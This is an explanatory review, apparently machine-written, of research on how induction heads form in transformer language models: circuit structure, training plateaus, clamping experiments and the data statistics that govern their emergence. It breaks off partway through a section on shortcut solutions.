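# Do explanations of how induction heads form predict other circuits in frontier models?

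## What induction heads are and how they form

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If the text contains "A B" and then a second "A", the head raises the probability that "B" comes next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described such heads in 2021, and others have since found them in models ranging from small two-layer models to systems with billions of parameters. The heads form early in training, within a short period. Nobody has explained in comparable detail how any other mechanism in a language model forms.

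Researchers want to know whether the explanation of how induction heads form also applies to other mechanisms. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, contain many of these, but their developers rarely publish the weights, let alone the copies saved during training that an outsider would need to watch a mechanism form. An explanation that held for more than induction heads would let people use small models to reason about frontier models. It might also give some warning of dangerous behaviour, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) worried could emerge in training as abruptly as induction heads do. Most later work builds on their study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

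### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Each position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns it into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, with higher logits for more probable tokens. Most layers pair a set of attention heads with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another.

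Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split the work of a head into two operations that one can study separately. The query-key part settles where the head reads from. The current position supplies a query vector and each available position a key vector, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. The output-value part settles what the head copies from there. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ for the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The head then adds

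$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine $A$; the matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ determine what arrives. A single head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds or thousands, so two heads can write to the same position without overwriting each other.

A model with one layer of attention heads can copy, but crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 heads copied significantly, mostly to places where general statistics made the copied token plausible. No head could reliably find the token that followed the last "A", because an attention score in a one-layer model depends on the two tokens it connects, not on their neighbours.

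### The circuit, token by token

A second layer removes the obstacle. For example, a text might repeat the four random words "copper lamp seven river". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "lamp" then encodes, in separate subspaces, that the current token is "lamp" and that the previous token was "copper". The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from the information about the previous token. At the second "copper", its query for "copper" matches the key at "lamp". The head's output-value part then copies the identity of "lamp" and raises that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when one head's output feeds another head's keys.

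The whole run looks like this, with a start marker placed in front of the text:

| Position | Token | Token copied in from one step back | Induction head attends to | Logit that rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copper | start marker | start marker | none |
| 2 | lamp | copper | start marker | none |
| 3 | seven | lamp | start marker | none |
| 4 | river | seven | start marker | none |
| 5 | copper | river | position 2 | lamp |
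| 6 | lamp | copper | position 3 | seven |
| 7 | seven | lamp | position 4 | river |
| 8 | river | seven | position 5 | copper |

Until a token repeats, the head has no match, so it attends to the start marker and copies almost nothing from it. The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it works even on strings that never appeared in the training text.

Real heads don't fit the standard description exactly. Elhage and colleagues later attached a correction to their diagram of which first-layer heads feed which second-layer heads, because a bug in their software had distorted it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a research organisation, ran a cleaner check in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. Scherlis took two-layer models without MLPs, replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one, and measured how much this reversed the increase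 in loss (the model's prediction error) caused by removing the head. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens as well as one raised this to about 75%. So the standard description fits the previous-token head almost perfectly, but the extended description of the induction head still leaves about a quarter of its effect unexplained, even in a model this small.

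The circuit can work in more than one way. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then attends to the position right after it.

### Two scores

Tracing weights in this way is hard in a large model, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated string of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying).

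The prefix-matching score puts a number on the attention. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show the model a random string of $n$ tokens twice, usually with $n = 50$, and compute

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha\big(i,\; i-(n-1)\big)$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is the attention the head pays from position $i$ to position $j$. In the copper example $n$ is 4, so position 5 should attend to position 2, as it does in the table. A perfect head scores 1.

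How many heads count as induction heads depends a good deal on the criteria researchers choose. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses prefix matching alone and finds that about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 of 1,024 heads qualify, whereas 3% would be about 30. The copying test can exclude heads that prefix matching alone would include. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but score negative on copying.

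In-context learning means using information in the prompt to predict better, without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measure it with a separate score for the whole model, which is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative when the extra 450 tokens help the model predict, and people usually quote its absolute value. In-context learning in this sense is broader than few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. Later researchers doubt that induction heads are responsible for most few-shot learning.

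### What happens early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They scored each one at a series of checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. In the models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, or 1 to 3 billion in the series of small models. For the large models, that window is perhaps 1–2% of training. Many papers call this abrupt formation a phase change or phase transition.

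Over the same window, the in-context learning score grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token at position 500 about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct token at position 50, on a geometric average. The loss curve has a visible bump at this point, where it falls more steeply than before or after. Everywhere else, the curve flattens steadily. Ordinary one-layer models developed no induction heads, and their loss curves have no bump.

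The first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book repeats the name "Dursleys" several times, and after the window the model predicts the end of that name far better. It predicts the first "Mrs Potter" worse than before, because every earlier "Mrs" in the passage was followed by "Dursley".

Some heads that pass the test on random tokens also perform more abstract tasks. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 helps translate between English, French and German. Another, with a score of 0.94, attends to earlier lines that fit the same template, such as a month followed by an animal, even when the words differ. These examples are hand-picked, but they led Olsson and colleagues to suspect that a copying circuit might underlie most in-context learning.

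To test for cause they used ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see what the model loses. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all in small models. In the small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They also altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the job, and the jump in in-context learning moved along with the heads. For the large models they had no ablations at all, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

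| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" arguably overstates the strength of the evidence for the large models. The small models had 200 checkpoints each, while the large ones had 14 or 15, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. One checkpoint fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next, for most of the series, at about 4.3 billion, which leaves roughly one inside the window. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once, and gave models that shared a dataset the same tokens in the same order, though small models trained on books alone went through the same change. The flat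 score afterwards is also weak evidence, because the mechanism behind it could change a great deal while the score stayed at 0.4. The score measures a difference between two positions, and it is nearly the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter one, because large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a text.

Olsson and colleagues raise a rival explanation, that the window in which induction heads form may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several kinds of composed head that form together, and the easiest of them to detect. If that is right, explaining when induction heads form partly explains when the others do too; otherwise, the account may cover only induction heads.

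### What an explanation could predict

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Someone who understands how one circuit forms might hope to predict whether another will form, when it will form, and which components will make it up. Getting one of these predictions right does not guarantee getting the others right.

Aoyama and colleagues measure when induction heads form in models trained on natural text. For artificial languages, they record only whether the heads form, because the smaller vocabulary would probably change the timing by itself. Measuring the timing also requires checkpoints from early in training, which are scarce. Pythia was the only public model family they judged usable. The first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time the heads have probably formed.

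Predicting the components is harder, even in a model with three layers and one head per layer. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that any two heads in different layers can form the circuit, so three versions compete and the starting weights influence which one wins. Large starting values in a version's own parts were not always enough for it to win. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 also needed a large starting value in a part it does not use, possibly because that part strengthened one rival, which then suppressed the other.

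Researchers describe the spread of induction heads in larger models differently. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads in models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The circuits do not grow in proportion to the total number of heads. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) finds induction scores spread over more heads as Pythia models grow, but concentrated in fewer heads in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The two results may be compatible, since the first paper counts the heads in a circuit and the second maps raw attention. Neither result would let anyone predict before training which heads will become induction heads.

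A circuit may share its components with other circuits. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that represents a recognisable property of the input. Superposition means that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, or more computations than it has heads, so that they overlap. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Where it holds, there may be no clear answer to which head performs a given computation.

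Finding the same circuit in a larger model is not the same as predicting a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues followed induction heads in models from two layers to forty, which is evidence about scale. Barez and colleagues use the term weak universality for the idea that separately trained models arrive at the same algorithms, and recurring attention patterns and circuits support it. But even if induction heads recurred in every model, that would not show how or when a circuit for arithmetic forms. To predict other circuits in a frontier model, an explanation of induction heads would have to extend both to a different circuit and to a model whose training outsiders have had no chance to observe.

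## Why parts that depend on each other form suddenly

In the copper example, the induction head finds "lamp" only because the previous-token head has written "copper" at that word's position. Early in training, the previous-token head writes nothing useful, so changing the induction head's query and key matrices barely affects the loss. Likewise, copying "copper" forward doesn't reduce the loss until a later head reads it. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the loss, so at first both heads improve very slowly. But every small improvement in one increases the gradient on the other, until they improve quickly together.

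Two numbers are enough to reproduce this. Let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of two parts, let the output be their product, and let the target be 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$, and gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$u' = v\,(1-uv), \qquad v' = u\,(1-uv)$$

where the prime means the rate of change over training time. If both start at 0.01, the product needs 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only another 2.2 to go from 0.1 to 0.9. If both start at 0.001, the first stretch is 2.3 units longer and the second is no longer than before. The first stretch is a plateau, a period in which the loss hardly falls. A part that works alone, with loss $\tfrac12(1-u)^2$, has no plateau. Its gradient is largest at the start, and it reaches 0.1 after a tenth of a unit.

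### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested whether induction heads form this way. Their method, clamping, overwrites chosen activations at every training step with the values a perfect component would produce, while the rest of the model learns. Most earlier researchers had intervened only on saved checkpoints.

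The models had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, which the model had to label. Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so memorising them didn't help. Without clamps, accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, because the model had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one. It then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

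They split the circuit into five steps and clamped various combinations of them:

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop of about 75,000 iterations |
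| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

From this they identify three interacting subcircuits. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, one matches the induction head's queries to its keys, and one copies the attended label to the output. Most earlier accounts focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy. The clamp on the previous-token head makes the second layer's task slightly easier, because it also keeps that head's output separate from everything else in the residual stream. A real second layer would have to disentangle them.

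The subcircuits also respond to different properties of the data. More classes of character slowed down matching but not copying, and more labels did the opposite. In an ordinary training run, either change delays the drop, so you can't tell from its timing which subcircuit caused the delay.

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The model scored about 98% with only the strongest of these heads switched on, and about the same with only the other seven. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so ablating heads one at a time would have suggested that seven of the eight did nothing. Singh and colleagues also retrained the model with each of the eight as its only second-layer head, and every version still learned the task, but later. The first layer was redundant too, with three previous-token heads that fed the induction heads in an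 overlapping pattern. So the three stages depend on each other, but the effects of heads that do the same job add up, and those heads can replace each other.

Clamping also shows that the more usual method, measuring a component at successive checkpoints, can mislead. When Singh and colleagues measured copying that way in an ordinary run, it too seemed to form abruptly, although it forms smoothly once the other parts are in place. An abrupt curve for one component may therefore only reflect when the parts it depends on formed. People who study a published model's checkpoints have only these curves, because clamping requires retraining the model.

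### How long the plateau lasts

The clamping study explains why there is a plateau but gives no formula for its length. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) derives one from a task simple enough to solve on paper. The model sees $T$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ random numbers, and must output a fixed linear function $W^*$ of the last one. It has to learn the function and learn to ignore the other $T-1$ tokens. Attention that concentrates on a few tokens is called sparse attention.

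Their toy model has one trainable attention score $s_t$ per position and one weight matrix $W$:

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(s)_t\, x_t$$

Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If $W$ starts at zero and all scores start equal, two numbers describe the whole of training. One is $w$, the progress of $W$ towards $W^*$, which ends at $\sqrt d$. The other is $a$, the score of the relevant token minus the score of any other token. The relevant token's share of attention is then $\alpha = 1/(1+(T-1)e^{-a})$, which starts at $1/T$, and the average loss is

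$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\alpha w}{\sqrt d}\right)^2 + \frac{w^2}{2d}\cdot\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}$$

The first term is the shortfall on the relevant token, and the second is noise from all the others. At the start $w=0$, and the loss is then one half whatever $a$ is. Attention therefore has no gradient at all until the weights have moved. The weights do have one, but it is tiny, because the relevant token makes up only $1/T$ of the average they work with. While $w$ and $a$ are small, and $T$ and $d$ are large, $\alpha$ is about $(1+a)/T$, and gradient descent on this loss reduces to

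$$w' = \frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad a' = \frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

The solution is $w=\sinh(t/T\sqrt d)$ and $a=\cosh(t/T\sqrt d)-1$. Training time $t$ appears only in the ratio $t/T\sqrt d$, so the plateau's length is proportional to $T\sqrt d$, apart from a logarithmic factor in the linearised escape time. If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, it starts with $B/T$ of the attention, and the plateau shortens to the order of $T\sqrt d/B$.

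With $T=256$ and $d=64$, $T\sqrt d = 2{,}048$. One unit of time is one training step at a learning rate of 1, or ten steps at 0.1. At $t=1{,}024$, $w$ has reached 0.52 of its eventual value of 8. The relevant token's share of attention has risen from 0.39% to 0.44%, and the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%.

After that the linear equations become too slow, because attention grows with $e^a$ and not with $1+a$. Putting $e^a$ back in both equations gives $a = w^2/2$, and both quantities then shoot up at $t = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;T\sqrt d$, or about $1.25\,T\sqrt d$. The logarithm disappears. This agrees well with the law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations, $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}B^{-0.99}$:

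| Occurrences of the relevant token | $T\sqrt d/B$ | Take-off at $1.25\,T\sqrt d/B$ | Plateau from the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B=1$ | 2,048 | about 2,570 | about 2,810 |
| $B=4$ | 512 | about 640 | about 710 |

Softmax makes the escape steeper, but networks without it, including transformers with linear attention, have sudden transitions too.

Repetition can also happen across training examples. Suppose that with probability $p$ the relevant token is one particular vector, the same each time. The plateau then scales as

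$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2 d+(1-p)^2}}$$

With $d=64$, a value of $p=0.1$ shortens it by about a sixth, and $p=0.5$ cuts it to a quarter. The weights that handle the repeated vector learn first, which shifts attention towards the relevant position and speeds up learning for all the other vectors. Later in training, however, the model with repetition learns more slowly, and more realistic models can overfit to the repeated examples.

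### From the toy model to an induction head

Zucchet and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer, with two layers and four heads per layer, on a harder version of the task in which the relevant token could be anywhere and carried a marker. The plateau and sudden drop remained, but the exponents changed to $d^{1.29}\,(T/B)^{0.80}$. Four occurrences of the relevant token now cut the plateau to a third of its length rather than a quarter. In a one-layer model, keeping the relevant token in a fixed position halved the exponent on $T$, from 0.58 to 0.29. Training time also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain SGD took up to almost a hundred times as long as Adam on the hardest versions. No power law fitted repetition across examples well, though more repetition still shortened the plateau.

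An induction head needs two sparse attention patterns, one in each of two layers. To test the theory on this case they used associative recall. The model reads a list of pairs such as Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A, then the query Z, and must answer Y. There was a single transition, with both attention patterns forming together, and the time to reach 5% accuracy followed

$$0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

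where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and plays the part of $d$. Repetition within the sequence made the skill appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to twice as soon. Too much of it taught the model shortcuts, such as answering with the most frequent value.

| Change | Toy model | Transformer, same task | Transformer, associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
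| Twice the sequence length or number of pairs | 2 times as long | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Twice the dimension or vocabulary | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of every effect, but not the exponents. The observed exponent for the number of pairs is more than twice what the toy model predicts. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that each of the two attention patterns contributes separately to the exponent.

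A proof by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, fits that suspicion. They study a simplified transformer with two single-head attention layers and a linear output, trained on sequences of $N$ item–label pairs followed by a query. If all weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of these grew large. They correspond to previous-token attention, matching and copying, which are much the same three parts that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. A model in which only those three could change learned in nearly the same way, but slightly faster.

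For the three-parameter model they prove that the parts always form in the same order:

1. Copying forms first, after a time proportional to $N$. Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the sequence, and this average contains the right label, so copying it to the output already reduces the loss a little.
2. Matching comes next, after a time proportional to $N^2$. Copying now works, so there is something to gain from attending to the right label. But the untrained first layer carries only a faint trace of each item to its label, which divides an already small gradient by $N$ again.
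3. Previous-token attention comes last, also within a time proportional to $N^2$. By then its gradient is strong and it follows quickly.

The plateau therefore grows in proportion to the sequence length when there is one attention pattern to learn, and as the square of the length when there are two. The measured exponent of 2.25 is close to 2, but the agreement could be partly luck, because the proof assumes plain gradient descent and a query that is always about the last pair, while the measurement comes from a four-layer transformer trained with Adam. By the same logic, the plateau for a circuit with three sparse patterns might grow as the cube. Zucchet and colleagues leave interactions between circuits to later work.

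### Other mechanisms that should have a plateau

The argument should apply wherever the right answer depends on a few tokens out of many and several parts must work before any of them helps, because nothing in it is specific to induction. Researchers have tried applying it to factual recall, to simple skills in public language models and to longer chains of heads.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies. The model first learned which birthplaces and employers were common, then stopped improving for a time, and then learned facts about individuals. To recall a fact, the model has to pick out the person's name from the surrounding text using attention, and until it learns to do this, most of the error signal goes to the wrong tokens.

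They tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at several points in training, then training a new model from scratch with those patterns in place of its own. With patterns saved after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than untrained ones, probably because the model at that stage attended to the words that indicate the kind of fact and ignored the name.

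The recall circuit has another attention step, which gathers the tokens of a name. It formed within a few hundred training steps, well before the rest of the circuit. The theory predicts this if gathering these tokens is useful by itself, and here it may have been, since it helps predict which sentence template comes next.

A competing explanation is that the model has to see the same person several times before it can learn that facts belong to individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which supports this. But it can't be the full explanation, because the model with borrowed attention patterns saw each person just as rarely and had no plateau. The borrowed patterns came from a model that had already seen many biographies, though, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

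In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models trained on ordinary text, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters with ten random starts for each. They tested three skills: repeating a sequence, completing a pattern, and indirect object identification (for instance, working out that John gave the drink to Mary when a sentence has introduced both). For each skill, they found the first checkpoint where the model's top answer was right and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. This produced most of the skill in the earlier checkpoint. Repetition needed both a previous-token head and a copying head.

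So in these cases attention was the last part to form, and what the heads copy and the layers that use it were already good enough. In the toy model too, the weights begin to learn before attention does. The experiment doesn't show that the missing heads had lacked a gradient until then. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads because they had the largest effect, and they point out that the skills are elementary and that all the models have fewer than a billion parameters.

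In their artificial tasks, sparser attention was not always harder to learn. In one task, each output bit indicates whether an odd or even number of $s$ chosen input bits, out of $S$, are ones. With $S=16$, the hardest case was $s$ around 8. With $S=32$, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless $s$ was 1 or 32. The theory can probably accommodate this, because attending to only seven of eight relevant bits gives predictions no better than guessing. More relevant tokens therefore mean more parts that have to work together, except when $s=S$, where the untrained, uniform attention is already correct. Predicting the length of a plateau then requires knowing whether finding only some of the relevant tokens helps, as well as how many there are.

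A plateau may also be so long that the mechanism never forms. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) extends the induction task to chains. Given "a = 3, b = a, c = b", for example, the model must trace c back to 3. When the training target was only the final answer, all 64 transformers failed to learn three-step chains, whatever their depth. When the target also included the intermediate tokens, models with enough layers learned even five-step chains.

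In a 24-layer model that Muşat followed closely, the loss fell slowly for 450 passes through the data, and then an induction head formed abruptly. The head for the second step appeared soon after and reused the induction head. The third step's head came next, and the fourth's much later. Large language models solve such chains without special training. If this explanation is right, ordinary text must contain enough easier problems to reward the early links on their own. Predicting a new circuit would then require knowing which of its parts the training data rewards separately, as well as its final structure.

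### Parts that help on their own

The same equations predict no plateau for a mechanism whose parts each reduce the loss a little by themselves. Suppose the output is the sum of $n$ small contributions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the target is again 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-\sum_i x_i)^2$, and every part changes at the rate

$$x_i' = 1-\sum_j x_j$$

When the parts don't depend on each other, they can all start learning immediately. The gradient is largest on the first step, the loss falls at once and then levels off, and adding more parts only makes it fall faster. If the parts have separate targets and learn at different speeds, the total loss is a sum of exponentials, which is still steepest at the start. A mechanism made of dozens of weak heads, each slightly improving a few predictions, should therefore improve gradually from the beginning.

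Overlapping features may behave similarly. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared small networks with and without superposition. Without it, the networks learned one feature after another. When features had to share dimensions, the loss fell roughly as one over training time, whatever the statistics of the data, and up to ten times as fast as without superposition. This result comes from a simplified setting in which one network learns to imitate another, with no attention heads.

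Many mechanisms probably lie in between. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies several softmax heads that must attend to past positions of unequal importance, and they learn the task in stages. These stages appear only if the weights and attention patterns can change together, so freezing some of them would hide the stages. This is also a reason for caution about clamping.

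The shape of a loss curve isn't enough to identify the kind of mechanism that produced it. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) explains that many skills, each appearing abruptly at a different time, can add up to a smooth curve. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that a sharp change in a model's loss or accuracy doesn't imply that any single component changed sharply. The more direct test is to supply some of the parts and see whether the model then learns the rest without a delay, as Singh and colleagues did for the induction head and Zucchet and colleagues did for facts.

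Both of those experiments used small models and artificial data. In the theory behind them, training plateaus when it is near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss could still go lower. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that this theory applies most directly to early learning and to simple settings. In larger models, noise and interactions among very many parameters add to the saddle-point effects or replace them. Induction heads form early and have few stages, so they are close to the best case for the theory.

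## Which patterns in the training data produce the circuit

An induction head reduces the loss only where text repeats itself, so training would not strengthen one if no pair of tokens ever recurred. Names and phrases recur often in ordinary text, and a tokenizer usually splits a rare word into the same pieces each time. Text can repeat in several ways, and they don't all have the same effect on the circuit, although in the theory of plateaus repetition is a single quantity that makes the circuit form earlier.

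### How often a token recurs, and what follows it

Aoyama and colleagues measure two kinds of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those recurring tokens that have the same successor as before. If $c(\cdot)$ counts how often a token $w$ or a pair of neighbouring tokens $b$ occurs in a context of $n$ tokens, then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac1n\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0),\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

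In the string "A B C D E F A B E F", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Only the pairs A B and E F recur, so the reliability is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

One experiment used natural web text, cut into chunks and filtered to vary how many chunks contained a repeated pair. When 30% of the chunks contained one, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition made the heads strengthen faster but did not significantly change when they started to form. That null result is only weak evidence against the theory that repetition shortens the plateau, because the correlation was −0.64, in the predicted direction, and the test had too few models to detect anything but a very strong effect.

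For finer control, they trained 60 small two-layer models, each on artificial text with its own frequency and reliability. A program chose each token according to how often it follows the previous one in web text, and imposed the two values on the second half of each 64-token context. A curve fitted to the models' final prefix-matching scores puts the boundary at

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

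| Frequency | Reliability on the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency. In the fitted curve, doubling the reliability has the same effect as raising the frequency about sixfold. Heads formed at frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.3 but not at frequency 0.3 and reliability 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. This is probably because at reliability 0.1, copying gives the wrong token nine times out of ten, no matter how often there is a chance to copy.

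The boundary marks where the fitted score reaches 0.5, halfway to a perfect head, so models can have heads below it. At frequency 0.1, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.37, but the trained models already had heads at 0.3. The fitted score at that frequency is 0.24 for reliability 0.3 and 0.03 for reliability 0.2. Evenly spread attention would score about 0.02, so the fit is consistent with the trained models in placing the appearance of heads somewhere between reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.3.

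The boundary is less accurate for natural text. In 64-token stretches of CC-100, the web corpus that supplied the statistics for the artificial text, the frequency is 0.17 and the reliability is 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on CC-100 with this context size do form induction heads. Adjusting for the artificial text repeating only in its second half doesn't close the gap. Averages may be the wrong summary because natural text, unlike the artificial text, doesn't have the same repetition rate everywhere. Some passages hardly repeat and others repeat constantly, and the repetitive ones may be enough for induction heads to form.

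### What kind of text repeats

The artificial text in those 60 models inherited many other properties from web text. To find out which of them matter, Aoyama and colleagues built nine random processes and used each to generate training data. They varied three properties:

- Local dependency means that the current token affects which token comes next.
- Categories are groups of tokens with similar successors, rather like parts of speech.
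- The overall token frequencies were uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, as in natural language, a few tokens are very common and most are rare.

Without local dependency all tokens have the same successors, so separate categories cannot exist. That leaves nine combinations out of twelve.

| Frequency and reliability | Six processes with local dependency | Three without |
|---|---|---|
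| 0.1 and 0.1 | No heads | No heads |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Heads only with both categories and Zipfian frequencies | No heads |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Heads in all six | No heads |

Categories and Zipfian frequencies therefore matter only close to the boundary. The evidence that local dependency is essential is weaker than it appears from the table, because the right-hand column holds only for the prefix-matching score. At 0.9 and 0.9, models trained without local dependency did well on other measures, including how strongly a head raises the correct token's logit. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain the discrepancy and suggest that these models may copy by some other mechanism. The three processes without local dependency also differ from the rest in being much harder to predict, with 9.5 to 13.3 bits of uncertainty per token compared with 6.2 to 6.5.

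The interest in Zipfian frequencies comes from earlier work on image classification. In 2022, Chan, Santoro and colleagues gave transformers sequences of labelled images and tested when the models used the examples in the sequence and when they relied on associations stored in their weights. As Aoyama and colleagues summarise the results, the models relied more on the sequence when the data were bursty (the same items clustered together), when the images within a class varied more, and when class membership changed. A Zipfian distribution was the only property that produced both kinds of learning at once. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the main effects in a minimal attention-only network, and traced learning from the sequence to an induction head that forms abruptly and then competes with memorisation. Burstiness alone can't show whether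 a sequence's frequency or its reliability matters more, because making the sequence more bursty raises both.

### When the same repetition produces a different circuit

Training on text where copying helps prediction can fail to produce an induction head, because the model may find another way to locate the right token. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) analyses a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the two trigger–output pairs. The answer is therefore always in the middle of the sequence, and a model can score 100% by attending to the middle without looking at the trigger. This shortcut fails when the two numbers differ.

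Which solution the model learns depends on how varied the gaps are across the training set. If a share $q_\ell$ of the sequences has gap $\ell$, the relevant quantity is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

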